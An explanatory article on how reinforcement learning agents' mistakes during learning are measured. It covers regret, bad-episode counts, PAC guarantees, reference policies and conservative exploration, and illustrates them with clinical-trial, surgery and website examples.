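# Regret and sample complexity as measures of an agent's mistakes during learning

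## Why measure an agent while it is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by acting and observing what follows. While it learns, it makes mistakes that a better-informed program would avoid. Two measures of these mistakes are regret, which is the total reward lost to them, and sample complexity, which in one of its senses counts how often the loss is large.

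### An agent that chooses treatments

Suppose a hospital uses a program to treat high blood pressure. Each new patient is treated for twelve weeks, and every week the program chooses one of three drugs. The program is the *agent*. The *state* is what the program knows about the patient that week, such as the latest blood pressure and any side effects, and the *action* is the drug it chooses. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. In this example, it is 1 if the patient's blood pressure stays in the target range that week and 0 otherwise. One patient's twelve weeks make up an *episode*. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in an episode, so here H = 12. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a patient with eight good weeks gives a return of 8.

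A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a set of odds for choosing among the actions. Two patients under the same policy can fare differently by luck, so theorists judge a policy by its *expected* return, the average over a very large number of patients who start in the same state. They call this average the *value* of the policy π in the starting state s:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | s₁ = s],

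where E stands for the expected value and r₁ to r_H are the rewards of the successive weeks.

The usual model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the horizon, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption in a clinic, where a drug that failed in week two may still matter in week nine. As Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a designer can always make the assumption true by including the patient's whole history in the state, though the number of states may then become unmanageable.

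Any such MDP has at least one *optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. An agent that knew the transition probabilities and rewards could compute one by reasoning backwards from the last week. The learning agent does not know them and has to learn them from its patients.

When a task has no natural last step, theorists multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, so that distant rewards count for less and the sum of rewards stays finite. Gazi and colleagues describe an equivalent process that continues after each decision with probability γ and otherwise stops. With γ = 0.99, it lasts 100 steps on average, and 1/(1 − γ) is therefore called the "effective horizon".

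The simplest case has one state and a horizon of 1. Each patient gets a single treatment, the agent sees the result, and the next patient arrives in the same condition as the last. This is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and its actions are called "arms". An action in a bandit doesn't affect the situation in which the agent makes its next choice, but in an MDP it can, as when this week's drug affects the patient's condition next week.

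### Why the agent must explore, and what exploring costs

An agent finds out how well a treatment works only by giving it to someone. A *greedy* agent tries each treatment once and from then on uses whichever has the best record. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recalls the classic example of how this fails. Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 40%. There is a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) that A fails its first patient and B cures its first. A's recorded success rate is then zero, and B's can never drop that low, so the agent gives B to every later patient and loses an average of 0.3 cures per patient for as long as it runs. The same paper cites proofs that the agent still gets stuck with substantial probability even after many initial samples of each treatment.

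So the agent sometimes has to choose an action that does not look best, in order to learn about it. This is called *exploration*, and choosing the action that looks best is called *exploitation*. Berry (2025) gives a small example in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a biostatistician's account of bandit ideas in medicine. Four patients arrive in turn, and there are two treatments. At the start, every cure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each treatment. Treatment 1 cures the first patient but not the second. Its expected cure rate is now 1/2, the same as that of the untried treatment 2, so the third patient has no reason to prefer either.

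Treatment 2 is the right choice for the third patient only because its result helps in choosing the fourth patient's treatment. If it cures the third patient, its expected cure rate rises to 2/3, and the fourth patient gets it too. If it fails, the fourth patient gets treatment 1, with an expected cure rate of 1/2. The fourth patient's chance of a cure is the average of the two, 7/12 or about 0.58. If the third patient gets treatment 1 again, the corresponding figures are 3/5 and 1/2, and the fourth patient's chance is only 0.55.

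In this example, learning requires no sacrifice from the patient. Often, though, the more informative treatment is also the one that looks worse, and the patient who receives it gives up some chance of a cure for the benefit of later patients. Berry calls the two aims of treating current patients well and learning for later ones "earn and learn", and notes that they frequently conflict. He also gives figures for the benefit of learning. Under the same starting assumptions, a trial that does not use its own results cures half its patients on average, the best possible strategy for 100 patients cures 64.9%, and an agent that knew both cure rates from the outset would cure two thirds. Even the best strategy therefore cures a little under two fewer patients per hundred than that agent, because it has to learn the cure rates.

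How much an agent should explore depends on the problem. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that the greedy rule does well in the long run if the agent knows enough about how the arms' rewards are related that learning a poor arm's average reward is enough to show that the arm is poor. Without that property, the rule's regret keeps growing at a constant rate. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) adds that a policy that keeps exploring loses reward throughout a run, while a greedy-like policy loses a lot only in the runs where it gets stuck. If few patients remain, the greedy-like policy can therefore lose less on average. The case for exploration is strongest when the agent has a long time to use what it learns.

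### Final policy, total reward and mistakes on the way

After an agent has treated its patients, we might want to know how good its final policy is, how much reward it collected in total, and how many patients fared much worse than they needed to, and by how much. The last two both concern the whole run, but the total reward can be the same whether every patient did slightly worse or a few did much worse.

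In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) write that other important work considers the performance of the learned policy, whereas they are interested in "the performance of the learning algorithm during learning". They therefore compare the rewards the algorithm collects as it learns with the rewards of an optimal policy.

The quality of the final policy is all that matters when practice is harmless. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where crashes hurt no one, and then deployed it as a fixed controller. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the same point by contrasting two kinds of test. A cosmetics firm that compares several formulas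 for a cream cares only about the one it eventually sells, not how the others performed in testing. In a trial for a severe disease, every participant is ill and a wrong treatment does great harm, so testing and curing happen at the same time.

Systems that learn from people are usually closer to the second kind. According to Gazi and colleagues, exploration in these systems risks harming people, burdening them, or driving them away, for instance when someone deletes a health app that sends badly timed messages. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a current example, the ADAPT trial, which plans to enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each. A reinforcement learning algorithm will personalise activity suggestions for roughly half of them. Before the algorithm takes over, each of these patients goes through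 a week of pure exploration, in which actions are chosen at random with even odds.

Not everyone agrees that losses during learning count in a medical trial. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the monitored clinical trial as an example where they do not, because doctors watch for adverse effects and the aim is a good policy afterwards. Monitoring limits the harm, but participants can still receive a worse drug. If a trial divides participants equally among four treatments, three quarters of them get something other than the best one, an instance of the general pattern described in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*.

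How much weight a trial should give to its participants' treatment depends partly on how many patients there will be later. Berry contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns there a year. Participants in a coronary artery disease trial are a tiny fraction of those who stand to benefit. A Tay–Sachs trial may include a large share of everyone who has the disease, and *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* concludes that the participants' treatment should take priority in such cases.

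It would be convenient if an agent that did well during learning also ended with the best possible final choice. Bubeck and colleagues proved that in bandits the two aims pull apart. Take a rule for assigning n patients among three or more treatments, each of which either works or fails, and suppose that on every such problem its expected total loss during the trial is at most a constant times some function B(n). Then, for at least one ordering of the treatments, the treatment it recommends at the end falls short of the best one by an expected amount of at least

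(g/2) · e^(−D·B(n)),

where g is the gap between the best treatment and the runner-up and D is a constant that depends on the treatments. (They call this final gap "simple regret", although it concerns a single choice and is not a sum.) The smaller the loss during the trial, the larger this minimum error.

Good bandit algorithms keep the total loss to the order of the logarithm of n, but the error of their final recommendation can then shrink no faster than a power of n. Equal allocation loses far more during the trial, but its error shrinks exponentially fast. The difference arises because an algorithm that limits losses during the trial gives the inferior-looking treatments to very few patients, and so few results can be misleading. The theorem applies to large trials, and Bubeck and colleagues also found that for small or moderate n, the bandit algorithms can make the better final recommendation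 as well.

In *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017) address a related conflict, between earning reward and estimating every arm accurately, by letting the designer choose how much each matters. Their objective gives weight w to the average reward and weight 1 − w to the accuracy of the estimates. They had educational games in mind, where researchers want to know how well each teaching strategy works but a bored student may leave for good.

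### The shortfall, and how theorists write about it

We can measure an agent's mistakes during learning over episodes or time steps. Let K be the number of episodes and T the number of time steps, so that T = KH when every episode has H steps. If each of 500 patients is an episode with twelve weekly decisions, K = 500 and T = 6,000. In a bandit, each episode has one step, so K = T. Jaksch and colleagues study a single run without episodes, so only T applies.

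In episode k the agent uses some policy π_k. The *shortfall* of that episode, written Δ_k, is the expected return of a reference policy minus the expected return of π_k, both from the state in which the episode starts:

Δ_k = V^ref(s₁) − V^(π_k)(s₁).

The reference policy is usually optimal, in which case the shortfall is never negative. If the best policy gives a kind of patient 9 good weeks on average and the agent's current policy gives 7.5, the shortfall is 1.5 weeks. It stays 1.5 even if this patient has 11 good weeks, because the definition compares averages. The agent cannot observe its own shortfall, since computing it requires the probabilities the agent is trying to learn. The regret is the sum of the shortfalls over all K episodes, and the bad-episode count is the number of episodes with a large shortfall.

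Theorists write the threshold for "large" as ε. With ε = 0.5, a policy counts as near-optimal if patients lose, on average, no more than half a good week compared with the best policy. No agent can be certain to learn well, because its first hundred patients might all respond untypically. A guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a second small number. If δ = 0.05, the guarantee may fail in up to one in twenty complete runs of the learning process, which is different from failing one patient in twenty within a run. Guarantees that allow for both are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

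Most results state how fast a loss grows, not its exact size. A total loss is O(√K) if it is at most some constant times √K. Õ(√K) also leaves out logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly (the natural logarithm of a million is about 14). The symbol Ω denotes a lower bound. A total loss is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than K, so that the average loss per episode tends to zero. For example, √K is sublinear. When K goes from 10,000 episodes to a million, √K rises from 100 to 1,000, but √K divided by K falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The greedy agent stuck on treatment B has a linear loss, and its average loss never improves.

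Growth rates are of little use for judging short runs. Chen and colleagues give √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, as an example of a bound on the total shortfall, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the blood pressure program with three drugs and, say, ten states, the bound for 500 patients is about 5,090 good weeks lost out of 6,000. For 50,000 patients it is about 50,900 out of 600,000. The bound thus allows 85% of all weeks to be lost in the first case and 8.5% in the second, and the omitted constant and logarithms would raise both figures.

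## How do total regret, bad-episode counts and average return judge the same agents?

A run of K episodes gives a list of K shortfalls, Δ₁ to Δ_K. Regret and the bad-episode count are two ways of reducing that list to one number, and Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define them side by side. The regret is the sum of the list:

R(K) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K.

The bad-episode count is the number of entries above the tolerance:

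N_ε = the number of episodes k with Δ_k > ε.

Dann and colleagues count bad episodes over an endless run, but the examples below stop after K episodes. Every episode over the tolerance adds 1 to the count, whether it is just over or the worst possible.

Researchers can also compute regret and sample complexity from the shortfall at each time step. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) sum these shortfalls to get the regret and count those above ε to get the sample complexity. They describe regret as a measure of cost and sample complexity as a measure of how efficiently the agent learns, and note that a low value of one does not imply a low value of the other.

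### Three agents with a regret of 10

Suppose the return of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the reference policy has an expected return of 1. Three agents each run for 1,000 episodes:

- Agent A has a shortfall of 1 in its first 10 episodes and none after that.
- Agent B has a shortfall of 0.01 in every episode.
- Agent C has a shortfall of 0.2 in its first 50 episodes and none after that.

| Agent | Regret | Average expected return | Episodes with a shortfall above 0.1 | Episodes with a shortfall above 0.005 | Expected return in episode 1,000 |
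|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.99 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| C | 10 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The three agents have the same total regret and the same average return. Their bad-episode counts differ, and the ranking by count depends on the tolerance ε. B is best and C is worst at ε = 0.1, while A is best and B is worst at ε = 0.005.

The tie in regret also depends on the length of the run. After 500 episodes, B has a regret of 5 and the other two already have 10. After 10,000 episodes, B's regret has grown linearly to 100, while the other two still have 10.

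An agent like B can easily arise in practice. According to Dann and colleagues, many algorithms designed for one tolerance stop learning once they find a policy within it. If the designer sets ε = 0.02, such an algorithm could keep a policy that is 0.01 short of optimal forever, with no further bad episodes.

### Which agent suits surgery, and which suits film recommendations?

Suppose each episode is an operation, with a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Agent A's first ten operations are certain to fail. Agent B raises every patient's risk of failure by one percentage point, and agent C raises the risk for its first fifty patients by twenty points. Each agent causes ten extra failures on average, so all three have the same regret.

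For these 1,000 patients, B seems the best choice. A patient might reasonably accept an extra risk of one in a hundred if a surgeon explained it, but no one would agree to be among A's first ten. The argument for B weakens as the number of patients grows. Over 100,000 operations, B would cause 1,000 extra failures, while the other two agents would still cause only ten each.

With film recommendations, the long run matters more from the start. A useless suggestion wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, or at worst an evening, and a large service makes millions of suggestions. Over a million suggestions, B would lose 10,000 successful ones, while A and C would each lose ten. The service should therefore choose A or C. It might prefer C if A's ten useless suggestions would all go to one new subscriber, who might then cancel.

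Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar distinction. Regret suits an agent that will run for a long time where occasional mistakes are tolerable, but it suits a clinical trial badly, because the trial cannot keep giving patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm improves. For such cases Steier recommends a PAC guarantee on the policy that the algorithm outputs after a stated number of episodes. This only partly answers Steier's objection, because it protects later patients but does not limit the harm to patients during the learning phase.

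Dann and colleagues also use a medical example. When an algorithm learns to choose drug treatments, they want to distinguish infrequent severe complications from frequent minor side effects. They represent the first as a few large shortfalls and the second as many small ones. Agents A and B fit these two descriptions and have equal regret. A bad-episode count distinguishes them if its tolerance lies between the two shortfall sizes, as 0.1 does here.

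The example works only if severe complications produce large shortfalls, and often they would not, because a shortfall is a difference between average returns. Suppose one drug kills one patient in a hundred and cures the rest, and another cures everyone but causes a headache that lowers the return by 0.01. If death gives a return of 0 and a cure without side effects gives 1, both drugs have a shortfall of 0.01 in every episode, so regret is the same for both, and so is the count at any tolerance. The count reflects severe complications only when the agent's policy makes them likely for the patient it is treating.

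### Regret as the area under the counts

The choice of tolerance matters less if we look at the count for every tolerance at once. Suppose we plot N_ε against ε. For agent A, N_ε is 10 from ε = 0 up to ε = 1, where it drops to zero. For B, it is 1,000 up to ε = 0.01, and for C it is 50 up to ε = 0.2. The regions under the three graphs are rectangles of different shapes, each with an area of 10.

The area always equals the regret, provided that no shortfall is negative. To see why, take a single episode with a shortfall of 0.2. It counts as bad for every tolerance from 0 up to 0.2 and for none beyond that. It therefore adds a strip of height 1 and width 0.2 to the graph, and the area of the strip is the shortfall itself. Stacking the strips for all K episodes gives

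R(K) = ∫₀^∞ N_ε dε.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, no shortfall can exceed the horizon H, and the integral can stop there.

Most agents have shortfalls of several sizes, so their graphs look like descending staircases. For example, an agent might have a shortfall of 0.5 in 4 episodes and 0.1 in another 80. Its count is 84 for tolerances below 0.1 and 4 for tolerances from 0.1 up to 0.5. The area under its graph is 84 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 10, so its regret is again 10.

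A count at one tolerance therefore gives the height of the graph at one point, and regret gives the area under the graph but not its shape. The whole graph shows how many episodes had a shortfall of each size. Researchers who can compute the shortfalls lose nothing by publishing the whole graph.

The same picture is behind a theorem that turns a limit on the counts into a limit on regret. Steier states it as follows: if N(ε, δ) is a limit on the bad-episode count that holds for all tolerances at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then with the same probability the regret is at most of the order of

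∫₀^H min{K, N(ε, δ)} dε.

The minimum is there because K episodes cannot include more than K bad ones. A bad episode is by definition one with regret above ε, so Steier's informal explanation of the theorem, that each bad episode has regret of at most ε, can't be right. The argument with strips avoids this problem and agrees with the proof by Dann and colleagues, who integrate the limit on the count in the same way.

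The area under the graph equals the regret only if the agent never does better than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a hospital's existing protocol instead of an optimal policy. An agent does worse than the protocol by 1 for ten patients and better by 0.02 for 500 others. The losses and gains cancel, so the regret is zero even though ten patients were seriously harmed. The count at ε = 0.1 and the area are both still 10.

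### What regret adds to return

Average return is easier to compute than regret because it needs no reference policy. On a single task it also ranks agents in the same order. If the reference policy has the same value V^ref in every episode, then

average expected return = V^ref − R(K)/K.

For the three agents above, the average return is 1 − 10/1,000 = 0.99. V^ref and K are the same for every agent, so the agent with the lowest regret has the highest average return. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for bandits, where minimising regret is equivalent to maximising total expected reward.

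The equivalence requires the agents to face the same starting states, at least on average. If one agent treats sicker patients, its return will be lower even when its choices are just as good. The shortfall accounts for this because it compares the agent's return with what the reference policy would achieve for the same patient.

The choice between return and regret matters more when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the blood pressure program works in two clinics. In the first, the best policy gives patients 11 good weeks on average and the program gives them 10. In the second, where patients are sicker, the best policy gives 5 good weeks and the program gives 4.8. Judged by return, the program does much worse in the second clinic. But it falls short of the best policy by 1 week in the first clinic and only 0.2 weeks in the second, so it has more room to improve in the first.

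The difference matters in practice when researchers choose an agent's training tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn in many mazes, and uses "regret" for the shortfall in a single maze. One way to make an agent robust is to train it on whichever mazes give it the lowest return. But if some mazes have no solution, every policy gets the minimum return there, and the agent has no incentive to improve in the others. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way did not become capable in any maze.

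An impossible maze has a shortfall of zero because even the best policy fails there. *No Regrets* (2024) describes selecting mazes by shortfall as a remedy, since this gives unsolvable mazes low priority and should favour those where the agent can still improve.

The drawback of regret is that calculating it requires knowing the best achievable return. As *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out, the optimal policy is generally not available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate the best return because their mazes were small. In one type of maze, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. With three keys and ten chests, the calculation still involves comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for every maze.

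When such a calculation is too hard, researchers can use the highest return the agent has achieved so far on the task, which is one of the approximations *No Regrets* describes. If the agent has never found a good solution, this value is too low and the shortfall looks smaller than it is.

Subtracting the best return also doesn't put different tasks on the same scale. A shortfall of 10 points is large in a game with a maximum of 20 but trivial in one with a maximum of 10,000. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) handles this in one of its tests by also comparing the agent with a policy that acts at random. The agent sees a signal at the start of an episode and has to act on it at the end, up to 100 steps later. Its score is the percentage of runs in which its average regret is less than 75% of the random policy's.

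### When the bad episodes happen

Regret, average return and the bad-episode count all stay the same if we shuffle the episodes. Suppose agent A's ten complete failures all come at the end, after 990 perfect episodes. Its regret is still 10, its average return is still 0.99, and its bad-episode count is the same at every tolerance. So none of the three measures shows whether the failures came early or late, which matters a great deal to anyone about to rely on the agent.

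Final performance detects this case, because the expected return in episode 1,000 falls from 1 to 0. But it cannot distinguish the original A from C, since both end with a perfect policy. Measuring only the last episode can also mislead. If A fails in every hundredth episode, it looks perfect in episode 999 and useless in episode 1,000.

A *learning curve*, which plots performance against the amount of training, shows the order of events directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting it because two methods may reach the same final score even if one needs ten times as much interaction. The textbook also defines two summaries of the curve.

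The first summary is the area under the curve. Dividing it by the length of training gives the average return, as *AltNet* (2025) explains, and this leaves the ranking unchanged when all runs are equally long. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) favours the average over the final score because the final score can obscure how quickly and steadily an agent learned. That is true of many pairs of agents, but the average cannot distinguish A, B, C and the version of A that collapses at the end, since all four average 0.99. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning in Latent Observation Spaces* (2024) rightly warns that the area can be misleading by itself and that readers also need the curve.

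The second summary is the time to threshold, the first point at which performance passes a chosen level. With a threshold of 0.995, A passes in episode 11, C passes in episode 51, and B never does. With a threshold of 0.95, B passes in the first episode. Later drops in performance don't affect this measure. The version of A that collapses at the end passes both thresholds in episode 1, before any of its ten failures.

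Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that does depend on when mistakes happen. They are concerned with clinical trials, where treatment should improve as results accumulate. Existing guarantees on regret and on counts still allow an algorithm to use a very bad policy late in a run. Liu and colleagues instead set a limit on the shortfall in each round t. The limit shrinks as t grows, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm never exceeds it. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a limit that shrinks faster than order 1/√t.

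We can apply this to the example with a limit of 4/√t. In episode 10 the limit is about 1.26, so A's early failures are within it. In episode 50 it is about 0.57, well above C's shortfall of 0.2. By episode 991 it has fallen to about 0.13, and the version of A that fails at the end exceeds it ten times. B stays within the limit for all 1,000 episodes, but if its shortfall remains 0.01, it will exceed the limit after episode 160,000.

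## Which policy should the agent be compared with?

Regret and bad-episode counts both depend on the choice of reference policy. Suppose the blood pressure program has treated 500 patients, and its policies gave them 7.5 good weeks each on average. Its regret could be any of the following:

| Reference policy | Expected good weeks per patient | Regret after 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 9 | 750 |
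| Best policy that never switches a patient's drug | 8 | 250 |
| The hospital's existing protocol | 7 | −250 |

Patients receive the same treatment in all three rows. The program only has to match what the doctors already do to have low regret against the protocol, but it must learn nearly the best possible treatment to have low regret against the optimal policy.

### Optimal policies, restricted classes and hindsight

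An optimal policy is the strictest reference, but it can be hard to compute even when you know exactly how the environment works. For example, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies how to keep a quantity such as a room's temperature near a target using little energy, while random disturbances push it around. The optimal policy is a simple formula if there are no further limits, but no such formula exists once the temperature must also stay within a safe range.

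Earlier work on this problem therefore compared the agent with the best safe *linear* controller. A linear controller heats or cools in proportion to the distance from the target, so it has only one adjustable number. Schiffer and Janson point out that this can be a very weak reference. Suppose the temperature may rise five degrees above the target but fall only one degree below it. A linear controller that corrects cold firmly enough to be safe must correct warmth just as firmly, which wastes energy. An agent could match the best safe linear controller and still be far from the best safe policy.

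They instead take a class of controllers and override each one whenever it would push the expected temperature past a limit, steering the expected temperature to the limit. For classes that meet certain smoothness conditions, they prove regret of Õ(√T) against the best member if the disturbances are large enough, and Õ(T^(2/3)) otherwise. Earlier results also gave Õ(T^(2/3)), but only against linear controllers. A regret bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the best policy in the class is.

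Sometimes rewards change over time in ways that no one can predict. Theorists then usually compare the agent with the best *fixed* action in hindsight. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, define the regret of a bandit algorithm this way:

regret = (highest total reward from playing one arm in every round) − (the agent's total reward).

Suppose a website can show each visitor one of two headlines, A or B. The first 600 visitors would click only on A, and the next 400 would click only on B. The best fixed choice is A, with 600 clicks. An agent that shows A to the first 700 visitors and B to the rest gets 900 clicks. Its regret against the best fixed choice is −300, although it missed 100 clicks by switching late.

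Comparing the agent with the best choice for each visitor would count those missed clicks, but no agent can do well by that standard in general. If each visitor's response to each of the two headlines is a separate coin toss, every agent gets clicks from half the visitors on average, while someone who knew all the tosses in advance would get clicks from three quarters.

### A default that already works

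In many applications the agent replaces something that already works, such as a treatment protocol or a website designed by experienced staff. In some theories this default is a human mentor. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. Exploring under such a limit is called *conservative exploration*.

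Let μ₀ be the default's average reward per round and r(a) the average reward of action a. The agent's actions a₁, a₂, … must satisfy

r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀ for every t.

The company's α is 0.1. A small α permits little loss and so forces the agent to be cautious.

The left side minus the right side is the agent's reserve. Suppose the default earns 1 per round and α = 0.1. Each round with the default adds 1 to the left side and 0.9 to the right, so the reserve grows by 0.1. An untested arm might earn nothing, which would reduce the reserve by 0.9, so the agent must play the default nine times before its first experiment. If the new arm earns nothing, the total reward after ten rounds is 9, exactly the minimum. If it earns 0.5, the reserve falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and if it earns 1.2, the reserve rises to 1.2.

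The agent doesn't know an arm's true average, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with ranges of plausible values. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks the arm whose average could plausibly be highest, as the standard algorithm UCB ("upper confidence bound") does.
2. It calculates what the reserve would be after playing that arm if every arm other than the default were as bad as the data plausibly allow.
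3. It plays the arm if this reserve would not be negative. Otherwise it plays the default.

At first, the lowest plausible average for a new arm is zero, so each trial of the arm requires nine rounds of the default. When that lowest plausible average reaches 0.8, each trial requires only one round of the default. Once it passes 0.9, trials no longer use up the reserve.

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the default until the reserve covers all the regret that UCB might have over the whole run. The difference in cost is large. With A alternatives to the default and T rounds, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are of the order of

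- √(AT) for UCB without the condition,
- √(AT) + A/(αμ₀) for Conservative UCB,
- √(AT)/(αμ₀) for BudgetFirst.

In one of their test problems, the default earns 0.5 on average, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. With α = 0.1 and a million rounds, the three expressions come to 2,000, 2,080 and 40,000. Always playing the default would give a regret of 100,000. Including the constants and logarithms would change these figures, but the gap between 2,080 and 40,000 shows why it matters whether caution adds to the regret or multiplies it.

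Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra loss on the order of A/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the condition applies only to the final total. When the rewards of the alternatives can change arbitrarily, their bound on the extra loss rises to the order of A/(αμ₀)², or 1,600 in the example. They do not settle whether it has to be that high.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much regret the condition adds when the agent learns from preferences between pairs of items. In runs of 10,000 rounds, one of its conservative algorithms never broke the condition and had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained version. Always choosing the default gave 3.5 times the regret of that conservative algorithm.

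### Can the loss against the default stay constant?

The condition by itself is a weak guarantee over a long run. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that it allows a loss that grows linearly, in proportion to αT. If α is 0.1 and the default earns 1 per round, the agent could earn 100,000 less than the default over a million rounds without ever breaking the condition.

A stricter designer might want the total loss against the default to stay below a fixed number, however long the run. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that such a guarantee forces high worst-case regret against some other arm. If a bandit algorithm's worst-case regret against one arm is B, its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of the order of AT/B, where A here counts all the arms. With two arms and a million rounds, an algorithm that treats both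 alike can keep its regret against either to the order of 1,000. If it must keep its regret against the default to about 10, its regret against the other arm can reach the order of 100,000. This is because it must try the other arm very rarely to lose so little when the default is better, so it can't detect when the other arm is better.

*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) avoids this result by using a default that gives every action some probability. Its algorithm has nearly constant regret against such a default and Õ(√T) regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, if results arrive without delay. It builds on *phased aggression*, a method described in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025). The agent mixes the default with a learning algorithm and mostly follows the default at first. Whenever the results indicate that the default is a poor choice, the agent restarts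 the learning algorithm and doubles its share.

The result assumes that the default policy has some chance of choosing each arm, so it does not apply to a hospital protocol that never uses a certain drug. If the protocol uses the drug very rarely, the result applies, but the bound on regret against the best arm is weak.

### When exploring changes the situation

In a bandit, the agent can always return to the default and earn its usual reward, but in an MDP its earlier actions may have left it in a state where the default earns less. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, test their method on a warehouse that orders stock each month. If an experiment leaves the warehouse with too much stock, going back to the usual ordering rule won't bring back the usual profit until the surplus has sold. Playing the default may therefore not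 rebuild the reserve straight away.

Even stating the condition is harder here. Garcelon and colleagues reject a comparison of the rewards actually received, because an optimal policy could fail it through bad luck. They also reject an average over all the ways the learning process might have gone, since the agent sees only one of them. They settle on the expected reward of the sequence of policies that the agent actually used. For tasks with episodes, this means that after every episode k,

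V^(π₁)(s₁) + … + V^(π_k)(s₁) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V^def(s₁),

where V^def is the value of the default.

For a single run without episodes, their algorithm has regret of the order of √T, like the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues on which it is based. But their bound allows up to the order of √T steps on the default, whereas the limit for Conservative UCB grows only logarithmically. In tasks with episodes, their limit is also logarithmic. The result for single runs also assumes that, under every policy, the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

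In the warehouse test, the default policy earned an average reward of 0.565 per step in the long run, and the optimal policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative algorithm always met the condition. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster but broke the condition in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

### Good episodes that pay for bad ones

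The reserve protects the total, but a large reserve can allow some very bad episodes. With the hospital protocol's 7 good weeks per patient and α = 0.1, each patient on the protocol adds 0.7 weeks to the reserve. After 900 such patients the reserve is 630 weeks, and the next 100 patients could all receive a policy that gives them no good weeks. The total would then be 6,300 weeks for 1,000 patients, which just meets the condition.

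This is possible because the condition uses *signed* shortfalls, so that an episode better than the minimum offsets one that is worse. The alternative is to cut each shortfall off at zero before adding:

signed total = Σ Δ_k, cut-off total = Σ max{Δ_k, 0}.

In the earlier example, the agent did worse than the protocol by 1 for each of ten patients and better by 0.02 for each of 500 others. Its signed total is 0, and its cut-off total is 10, which is the area under its graph of bad-episode counts.

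*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) applies the cut-off to a fixed target S instead of a default. A round with average reward r adds max{S − r, 0}, so rewards above the target don't reduce the total. The paper proves that the expected total can stay below a constant, however long the run, if some arm's average reward exceeds the target. This is easier than finding the best arm because the agent can settle on any arm above S without adding to the total. The constant grows as the margin between the best arm and the target shrinks. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) uses the same cut-off when the agent also has limited resources.

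A cut-off total still permits a few large losses. The designer can exclude them by putting a condition on every policy the agent deploys. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected return above a fixed minimum. For the hospital, that minimum could be 6.3 weeks.

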